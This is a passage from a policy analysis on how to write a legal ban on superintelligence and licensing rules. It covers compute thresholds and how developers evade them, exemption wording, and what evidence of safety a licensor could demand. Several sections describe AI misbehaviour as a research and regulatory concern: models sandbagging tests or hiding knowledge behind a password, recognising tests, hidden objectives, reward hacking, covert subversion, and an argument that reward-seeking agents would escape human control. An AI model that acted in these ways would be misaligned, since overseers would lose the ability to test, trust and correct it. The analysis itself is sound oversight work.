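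Scher and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. After three years of such gains, a threshold of 10²⁴ would be equivalent to one of between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ at the start. Amodei guessed a fourfold yearly gain in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Sixfold is a high estimate, but a cautious drafter could reasonably plan for it.

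The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most past gains to innovations that help more as training gets larger, above all the transformer, the design behind current language models. It concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. If so, the exempt tier would loosen more slowly than the formula suggests, and a threshold near the frontier would loosen faster than one at 10²².

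Part of the thousandfold gap between the two texts can be seen as a margin for this progress. If efficiency triples each year, it takes a little over six years for 10²² operations to do what 10²⁵ do now. If it grows sixfold each year, it takes just under four. Over the decades a treaty is meant to last, progress would use up even that margin, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research.

Monitoring gets harder at the same rate. MIRI's draft requires any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone who wants to break the ban in a reasonable time needs a larger cluster, which inspectors can look for. But if efficiency triples each year, a single H100 would do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer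 computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

Officials can compensate by lowering the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the head of the department would have to cut the American threshold from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and to 3.7 × 10²³ after three to keep it equally strict. Each cut would require some developers to get a license for the first time, and they would lobby against it. A yearly schedule suits gradual progress better than sudden jumps. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. After another such jump, the threshold could be badly out of date until the next adjustment.

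Tiers based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, because a better algorithm would only bring a model to the next tier sooner. The OpenAI proposal quoted in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) uses such "successive capability thresholds". Before training, though, a developer can only forecast whether a model will reach a given threshold.

### Staying just below a line

Once a threshold exists, some developers will aim just below it, which economists call bunching. French labor law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just under that size. Nvidia did something similar after the United States restricted exports of its A100 chip in 2022. It sold China the A800, a version whose connections between chips were slow enough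 to stay within the limit.

AI developers lose little by bunching just below a threshold. A developer who reduces a planned run from 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to 9.9 × 10²⁴ gives up a tenth of the compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, better algorithms make up for that in about five weeks. So the American threshold would probably produce a series of models just under 10²⁵, about which the government might know little. MIRI's draft creates the same incentive at 10²⁴, but runs just below that line are already in the licensed tier, with inspectors present. A developer who wants to avoid inspectors has to stay below 10²², which means giving up much more compute.

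Developers can also split a run into pieces. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²¹ operations and then trains it further in ten more runs of the same size. Each run is below 10²², but together they total almost 10²³. Article IV of the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies sets its limits for each training run and has no clause that adds successive runs together. A drafter could close this gap by counting all the compute used to train a model and its earlier versions.

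The treaty draft guards better against splitting up the hardware. It forbids owners to break up a cluster to escape monitoring, and it treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work together. Chips can also calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that such operations should count for less. To prevent this discount, the draft counts the raw total or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

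Distillation would be harder to stop. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate answers generated by a powerful existing model. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's skill using a small fraction of the compute that trained the larger one. If a law counts only the operations that change the new model's weights, it leaves out the computation the powerful model used to generate the answers.

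### Who may move the line

In MIRI's draft, the technical body can update the compute thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto a change. The body's director can also make an emergency change that lasts up to 30 days without their approval. The technical body may test new models to check whether the thresholds are still adequate, so it can base changes on evidence about current systems as well as on forecasts.

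The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the decision to a council of 15 countries. The council needs a two-thirds majority to authorize a carve-out for, say, a medical project, but it can change the thresholds themselves with a simple majority of the members who vote. If the director proposes it, the council could therefore raise the limit for everyone with fewer votes than it needs to let a single medical project exceed it.

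The American bill would have one official, appointed by the president, make the yearly adjustment. Under S. 2938, the Senate's testing bill, the secretary may only propose a new definition of an advanced system, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and Congress Docket notes that Congress must approve the change. That would prevent a friendly secretary from quietly raising the threshold of 10²⁶, but it would also make it slower to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A law could let officials lower the threshold on their own but reserve increases for Congress.

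### Where the American bill stands

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. Bills that haven't been enacted lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders has to reintroduce his in January 2027. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he again called for a pause and a ban.

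In September, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democratic senator supported the ban, which is far from certain, it would be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, whose executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

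Less restrictive bills are easier to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her bill would give Congress more information about the work that Casar wants to halt, but would let developers continue it.

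## Writing the definition of exempt AI

When Sanders reintroduces his bill, its drafters can revise the wording. The definition of the exempt class needs particular care because developers will apply it themselves. It can be based on a system's intended use, training data, measured capability, autonomy, training compute, or developer.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the feature closest to the law's purpose, then asking when it becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. New York City's law on automated hiring tools didn't allow outsiders to check who was covered, because it left employers to decide that for themselves. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published the bias audit the law requires. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or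 had concluded that it didn't apply to them.

### Intended use and training data

An exemption based on intended use is easy to write into law, but developers can easily fake the intended use. Before training, an official can read the developer's statement of purpose but has nothing to check it against. After release, the official can look at how customers use the product, if the developer keeps records. The easiest way to evade the rule is to relabel a general model, for example by selling it as a "customer service assistant" while customers use it for whatever they like.

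Training data is better evidence. A model trained only on protein sequences and structures contains no information about computer networks. An inspector can examine the dataset before training starts, provided the developer hands over the real one, but it is hard to work out what data a finished model was trained on.

The easiest way around a data test is to start from a general model. A company can take a general language model, train it further on chemistry papers, and truthfully report that it used only chemistry data. So the definition has to cover the training data of every model that the new one builds on. Developers could also claim a domain as wide as "software". A model trained on most of the world's public code has also been trained on programs for breaking into networks and for training AI.

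### Capability and autonomy

Capability is the feature closest to the purpose of a ban. Bommasani and colleagues cite the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, as an example of a threshold on the product itself. Laboratories can test for lead, but there is no equivalent test for most dangerous abilities in AI. A developer can forecast these abilities before training by extrapolating from smaller models, but has to test the finished model to find out whether it has them. Even then, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

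A developer can also deliberately make a model score low on a test. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores. They also trained models to hide such knowledge unless the user typed a password. An exemption for weak models would give developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to lower them.

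Autonomy depends heavily on the software around a model, such as a loop that feeds its output back to it, a memory, and access to tools. Officials can inspect the planned software before training and test the complete system afterwards, but anyone can later attach the same model to different software. A developer could therefore sell a model without the loop and leave someone else to publish one for free. The developer could also add a button for a human to approve each step, knowing that most users will click it without reading.

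According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence. Testers would therefore have to observe a system working over a long period as well as grade its answers to single questions.

### Training compute and type of developer

Officials can check training compute in advance, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against using it alone, partly because an image model and a language model need very different amounts. Developers are also using more and more compute when a model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. The easiest way to evade the threshold is therefore to train a model that falls below it and let the model work longer on each problem.

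The type of developer is even easier to check in advance, from a payroll or a university's charter, but regulators can infer little about the model from it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small companies by headcount, while a threshold based on size would catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. American workplace safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. That makes sense because a small business usually has few injuries, but a small AI company can build a model as dangerous as a large company's. A large company could also qualify for an exemption by setting up a small subsidiary or paying a university to train the model.

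### How the European Union words its exemptions

The European Union's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and grading students. Under Article 6(3), a system used in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk duties if it is "intended to perform a narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk of harm. The Act's introductory notes give examples such as sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications. A system that poses no significant risk can also be exempt if it is meant to improve finished human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare material for an assessment.

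All four conditions depend on what the system is intended to do. Software that files job applications into folders could qualify. But if it puts the weaker candidates into a folder that nobody opens, it has in effect rejected them, and a regulator could argue that it materially influences the hiring decision, which Article 6(3) does not allow. The provider makes the initial assessment itself, without prior approval from the authorities. It must document the assessment, register the system, and show the authorities the documents on request.

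The exception for profiling is stricter. A system in a high-risk area is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their work, health, behavior or similar traits. The exception applies if the system "performs" profiling, whatever its provider intended. The folder software would probably fall under this exception if it ranked candidates by their work history.

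The drafter of a ban could copy this structure by exempting systems based on their purpose, then listing a few functions, such as writing and running programs, that always cancel the exemption. Copying Article 6(3) alone would be a mistake, because it applies to the finished product and not to the model inside it. A product that files documents might still be exempt even if it ran on a highly capable general model. This matters less in Europe than it would under a ban, because the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

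In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rough test, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold still doesn't count if it only transcribes speech or plays chess, and one below it can count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

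The condition about output would be useful in a ban because an official can see from a design, before training, that a model will produce only chess moves or diagnosis codes. A model that produces keystrokes needs different treatment, because it can do almost anything on a computer.

### The American bill's two definitions

The American bill bans superintelligence at every level of compute, so the wording of the ban also limits what can be exempt. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, described the ban in two different ways in September 2026. In their summary of 3 September, it covers any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". In their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, it covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

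The later wording is much narrower. A model that matches people at translation, programming and legal research, but does worse at most other things, might be illegal under the summary and legal under the release. The summary's wording could plausibly have permanently banned models already on sale, with no option of a license. The summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, which the release leaves out.

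Neither version specifies which humans to compare a model with. A model outperforms the average adult in many more domains than it outperforms the best specialists. Whether it outperforms people in "most domains" also depends on how someone counts them. Suppose a model outperforms people in four of eight listed domains, including mathematics, which isn't most, so it is legal. If an official splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same model outperforms people in six of ten domains and becomes illegal.

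Both versions also ban systems that could disempower humanity. The summary's example is "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", while the release mentions only overthrowing it. A propaganda generator might undermine a government without being close to superintelligent, so dropping "undermining" makes the ban more precise.

The sponsors may still have been working on the text when they published the summary, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September. The Associated Press, which obtained the bill before other news organizations, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or can "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity in its story in the Los Angeles Times. That paraphrase combines a verb from the release with a phrase from the summary. It doesn't settle how many domains count or whether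 easily modified systems are covered, and a court would go by the bill itself.

Casar's account of the bill suggests a criterion that is easier to test. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said on a press call that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Testers can give a model a research task and watch what it does. But "without human input" would need a definition too, or a company could comply by having one employee approve each new version.

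### Whether to define a ban by its outcome

The clause about disempowering humanity defines superintelligence by what it could do to the world. A corporate lawyer criticized this approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on LessWrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) She argues that if a law bans any AI that leads to human extinction, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late to enforce the law.

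An earlier LessWrong post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked how much of a problem it is to define AGI, given that laws use vague terms all the time. The lawyer replies that society can absorb a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about what counts as AGI. She also expects a ban to resemble product safety law, with fines that companies can treat as a cost of doing business. She thinks they would search its vague parts for loopholes, as multinationals do with tax law, and might legally avoid 80% of what the ban was meant to achieve.

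Her alternative is to ban measurable precursors and hold developers liable regardless of intent. She cites the thresholds used in nuclear arms control: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. For AI, she offers only illustrative examples, which are the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically.

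The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. International inspectors use the 8 kg figure to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an export control arrangement, so neither comes from a treaty ban. Deception is also far harder to measure than the weight of plutonium.

Her objection about timing doesn't fully apply to the American bill, because the bill bans the capability to disempower humanity, which would exist before anyone used it. But no one can safely test for that capability by letting a system try to disempower humanity, so prosecutors would have to rely on narrower tests of hacking, persuasion and planning. These skills are close to the precursors she wants in the law.

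Several commenters disagreed with her. One pointed out that most serious proposals already use limits on compute or chips, and she conceded that her claim had been too broad. Another argued that precise proxies can miss the danger entirely, as with the American assault weapons ban of 1994. Congress wanted to reduce shootings but keep hunting rifles legal, so it defined the banned rifles partly by their military-looking features. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mounts and flash suppressors and kept selling nearly the same rifles.

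The same commenter proposed that American and Chinese leaders publish a long list of forbidden activities, ban any new route to superintelligence as well, and threaten military strikes to enforce the ban. The lawyer replied that companies instruct their lawyers to find a way around the written text. She had also heard from participants that AI companies repeatedly got the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models weakened, even though signing it is voluntary.

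A catch-all clause could work in an agreement between governments, which can negotiate over unclear cases, but it is risky in criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that listed certain crimes and then added any other conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury", because it was too vague to give people fair notice. The American bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, so a vague definition would face the same challenge. A drafter could use the broad, outcome-based definition only to order a developer to stop, and reserve prison for people who exceed a measurable limit or ignore the order.

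### Three drafts tested on five systems

Here are three one-sentence exemptions, invented for comparison:

- **By use:** A system is exempt if its developer intends it for a single field.
- **By compute:** A system is exempt if its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, including the training of any model it builds on.
- **By capability:** A system is exempt if it scores below a set level on official tests of general reasoning, programming and unsupervised work.

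Suppose the drafter wants to exempt a chess engine, a protein-structure model (the 2021 AlphaFold) and a radiology classifier that labels chest X-rays. She wants a licensor to review a general language model fine-tuned for chemistry and a small coding agent. The compute used to train a language model is roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. If the coding agent's model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The chemistry model is Llama 3.1 405B with further training on 100 million tokens of chemistry papers. The further training adds only 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used to train the original.

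| System | Drafter's aim | By use | By compute | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Protein-structure model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Radiology classifier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Language model fine-tuned for chemistry | License | Exempt (wrong) | License | License |
| Small coding agent | License | Exempt (wrong) | Exempt (wrong) | License, if testers bring out its full ability |

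The draft based on use wrongly exempts both systems that need review, since chemistry and programming can each count as a single field. The draft based on compute covers the chemistry model only because it counts the original training. Without that clause, the company would report 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations and the model would be exempt.

A lower compute line of 10²², as in MIRI's draft agreement, would classify all five correctly. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could build an equally good coding agent below that line in about two years. Either line would also require a license for ESM3, the larger protein model.

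The capability draft classifies every system correctly in theory, but a company could train the coding agent and only then discover that it needed permission. Read literally, the draft would also require chess programmers to test their engines for general reasoning, which the engines can't attempt.

A better draft would combine features that officials can check before training. It could exempt a system that contains no general-purpose model, cannot run other software, and produces only one fixed kind of result, such as chess moves, protein structures or diagnoses. This definition would classify all five systems correctly. A company might hide a general model behind an interface that shows only diagnoses, but the exemption would not cover that system, and inspectors could check for such a model.

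The combined draft is too strict for harmless software that produces text, such as a grammar checker. Those systems would need a separate exemption with a low compute limit. The draft also doesn't address dangers within a field, such as a protein model that helps someone design a toxin. Other laws would have to cover those dangers.

### Clauses that keep an exemption from being misused

A drafter who lists exempt systems has to decide whether the list is closed or open. A closed list makes clear what is exempt, but a useful new kind of system stays restricted until someone amends the law. An open list that ends in "and similar systems" avoids this delay but leaves developers to judge what is similar. A closed list that officials can extend after publishing their reasons seems better for a ban, because a delay usually does less harm than a dangerous exemption.

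A "can easily be modified" clause, like the one in the 3 September summary, prevents a developer from avoiding the ban by leaving out a final step that anyone could add. The 1994 gun law had a similar clause for magazines that someone could "readily" convert to hold more than ten rounds. Words like "easily" and "readily" need a measure. In *United States v. Smith*, a 1973 case about a machine gun, a federal appeals court accepted that a conversion taking eight hours in a properly equipped workshop counted as "readily" done.

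Modifying an AI model can be cheaper still. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the model's refusals for less than $200. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the enhancements it studied improved performance on relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Without a budget, the clause could cover nearly every downloadable language model. A drafter could specify one, such as $100,000 and one month of work, and have testers spend it trying to make the system exceed the exempt level.

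An exemption should also end when someone changes the system substantially. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 50,000 times the amount in the chemistry example. That threshold is reasonable for deciding who has to write technical documents, but it would miss most dangerous changes. A ban could instead end the exemption when a developer adds a new kind of output, internet access, or the ability to run programs, even if the change involves no training.

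A drafter can soften a fixed threshold by making it a presumption that the developer can rebut. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. Such a clause would let the developer of a huge weather model show that it can only forecast storms. A drafter can also provide for models that fall below the threshold but turn out to be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues note that the AI Act has a scientific panel that can alert the regulator to such models.

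Finally, a fast track lets most harmless systems that fall under a broad definition go through a short review instead of a full one. The licensor still has authority over every system the definition covers. The developer might submit a short form that describes the system's outputs, training data and any model it builds on. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a fast track in its model licensing bill.

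This could be much cheaper than reviewing everything. In the earlier invented example, 900 systems were exempt, including 3 dangerous ones, and reviewing them all would have cost $1.8 billion a year. Suppose instead that a fast-track check costs $20,000 per system and sends 20 of the 900 on to a full review, including one of the dangerous ones:

| Yearly cost of the fast track | |
|---|---|
| 900 short checks at $20,000 | $18 million |
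| 20 full reviews at $2 million | $40 million |
| Harmless systems wrongly refused (5% of 19, at $10 million each) | $9.5 million |
| Total | $67.5 million |

A full review catches a dangerous system 90% of the time, so the fast track would prevent 0.9 dangerous releases a year at about $75 million each. Fully reviewing all 900 systems would cost about $833 million per release prevented. But the fast track would miss the other two dangerous systems, and it relies on what developers write on the form. The licensor would have to inspect a random sample of the systems the fast track lets through and punish false statements.

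## What evidence of safety a license could require

A licensor must review any system that isn't exempt, and the law must specify what the applicant has to show. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect companies to supply extensive testing, threat modeling and analysis. A law could require less than this or much more. The main options, from least to most strict, are passed tests, a safety case, a numerical bound on risk, and a formal proof. The law could also require experts to agree that the evidence is good enough.

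### Passing tests

Under a testing standard, the applicant would submit the model, its test results and full records of the testing. The licensor would repeat some tests and add others that the applicant hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define the measures and criteria themselves instead of validating the ones a company picked. The licensor would refuse a license if the model did anything on a list of forbidden behaviors, or if the applicant withheld access.

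Safety tests can measure what a model can do or how it chooses to behave. In a capability test, the model might try to break into a simulated company network. If it can't, that is good evidence that it is safe, provided the testers brought out its full ability. A strong model will break in, and its developer can then only argue that it behaves well. The licensor needs to know how many trials without misbehavior would support that argument.

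Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, a licensor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one fails. If the developer retrains the model to fix that failure, the result is a different model and the count starts again.

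A large company could afford to run three million trials. If each trial were an eight-hour programming job, 10,000 copies of the model could finish them in 100 days. But a failure rate of one in a million is a weak guarantee for a popular product. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still misbehave 100 times a day. To keep the chance of even one failure in a year below 1%, the rate would have to be under about 3 in 10 trillion, and showing that would take about 11 trillion trials.

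The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and they aren't. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and vary the details. A model that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the next, so the extra versions add little information. A standard correction from survey statistics is

effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (versions per scenario − 1) × correlation)

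If 1,000 scenarios are each run in 3,000 versions, and results within a scenario have a correlation of just 0.1, the three million trials provide about as much evidence as 10,000 independent ones. The bound then rises from one in a million to roughly one in 3,300. If every version of a scenario gave the same result, the trials would provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the bound would be about one in 330.

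The trials also don't represent real use. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase will pass every test that lacks the phrase. Attackers look for such weaknesses, so they find failures much more often than random sampling would. Recent models can also sometimes distinguish tests from real use.

More trials don't help detect a model that behaves well only in tests. Suppose a licensor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is like this. Since a trustworthy model and a deceptive one that recognizes every trial would both pass them all, the licensor's estimate should still be 10% after three million clean trials.

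### Why testing may never clear a long-term planner

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, base a proposed ban on this problem. Their article in the journal Science is about long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the definition in an interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast: an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the agent a numerical reward for success and adjusts it to earn more. The argument has four steps:

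1. An agent that tries to maximize its reward over a long period has an incentive to stop people from withholding the reward.
2. If it were capable enough to escape human control, it would probably do so.
3. No safe test can show whether a particular agent would. Giving it a real opportunity to escape is too dangerous, and a fake opportunity works only if the agent is fooled.
4. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build such agents above some level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

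The argument for the incentive in step 1 comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and it depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when that is worthwhile. It must lose little by experimenting with its own inputs. It also must not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would bring a high reward. Such an agent would eventually take over its own reward, then use more and more energy to prevent interruptions, because the risk of one never falls to zero.

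This is the step most open to doubt. Training with rewards strengthens whatever behavior earned them, so it might produce a habit of writing good code instead of a desire for reward. Cohen concedes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that served them any experience they wanted, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to say why. He replies that agents which search open-mindedly for reward should perform better in a complicated world, so the most capable agents will tend to be like that. This prediction about future training could turn out wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* offers some evidence for it, describing reward hacking, in which agents take risky, unintended routes to a higher reward, as common in reinforcement learning. But an agent that cheats on a programming exercise is still very different from one that would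 seize power.

Step 2 depends on the world's defenses as well as on the agent. Cohen points out that people could make escape harder, or could drift into a world where a system barely smarter than they are can escape. In 2024 he thought chatbots got most of their ability from imitating human text, with fairly weak reinforcement learning added. That is less reassuring now that reinforcement learning is a major stage of training at the leading companies.

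Cohen's case for step 3 is strong. He argues that a method of tricking agents could work for years, be documented in hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first agent that recognized the trick. The licensor would have no warning from the earlier results. But the step covers only behavior, and investigators can also examine a model's training data and internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. The result is encouraging, but the model was not trying to defeat the investigation with superhuman skill.

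Even if tests can't show that an agent is safe, a ban follows only if no other evidence can. Cohen himself has proposed a design that might provide such evidence. The agent works with one person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only its reward during the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so affecting the outside world can't increase that reward. A licensor could examine the design without relying on good behavior in tests. The sealed room limits the agent's commercial use, however, because the agent can't interact quickly with the economy. LawZero's staff profile, *Michael Cohen*, says he has looked for agents that violate the assumptions of his argument "with some success".

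Cohen accepts that his ban would stop some harmless agents, and says it should be relaxed as the science improves. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He would also use training compute as one rough sign of capability, but his suggested compute cutoff ranges from 10 to the "20 something" to 10 to the "30 something".

A looser definition would also change what the ban covers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommended prohibiting long-term planning agents "until proven safe", but its definition of these agents includes internal goals that the system generates itself and its creators can't see. A developer could argue that an agent with a goal written in plain code falls outside it, although Cohen's argument applies fully to such an agent.

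The argument is a good reason for a licensor not to accept test results alone as evidence that a capable planning agent is safe. An applicant would also need to explain why the agent has no reason to escape, or why it couldn't.

### Safety cases

A license could require a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. The applicant states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The licensor checks whether the evidence is sound and whether, if it is, the main claim follows. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

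An agreement that OpenAI signed in November 2026 shows what the smaller claims could look like. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
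- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model could plan subversion without showing any sign of it, finding no attempts would be weak evidence of safety. A licensor should test that claim hardest, and refuse the application if the model's written reasoning often left out what had influenced its actions. Uncertainty also adds up across the claims. If each of the four were 95% certain and the doubts independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%.

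In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody planned.

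According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that developers clean up training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run) to find gaps. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress. This responds directly to the weakness of behavior tests, although a developer can measure only the recognition it can detect. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

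The reviewers in OpenAI's proposal work for the developer. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would examine the safety case for a training run and that each could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A licensing law could keep these vetoes and add one held by someone outside the company.

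By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment here means that the model itself tries to act as people intend. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.

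The argument for continuing to train depends mostly on containment, which a licensor can check by attacking the sandbox. The argument is weaker once the model is released to customers who want it to use the internet. It would also be weak for a superintelligence, because the models that tested the sandbox might be far less capable than the system the sandbox had to contain.

A law must also say when a developer has to submit a new safety case. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November ties this to its capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities grow. The company wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. But its chief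 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. A licensor would need to run the measurement itself, using the same text and code for every applicant.

Mark and Scher would require a safety case for a model's release before development begins. That case would have to rest on plans and forecasts, so the licensor would need to review it again once the applicant had results to replace the forecasts.

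The main danger with a safety case is that the applicant writes it to justify a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left more than 40% of the identified hazards open. A licensor can guard against this by paying a separate team to write the best argument that the system is dangerous, and refusing a license if the applicant can't answer it.

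A safety case also goes out of date when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when an assumption fails. A license could work the same way. If the safety case depended on the system having no internet access, giving it a browser would suspend the license.

### A numerical bound on risk

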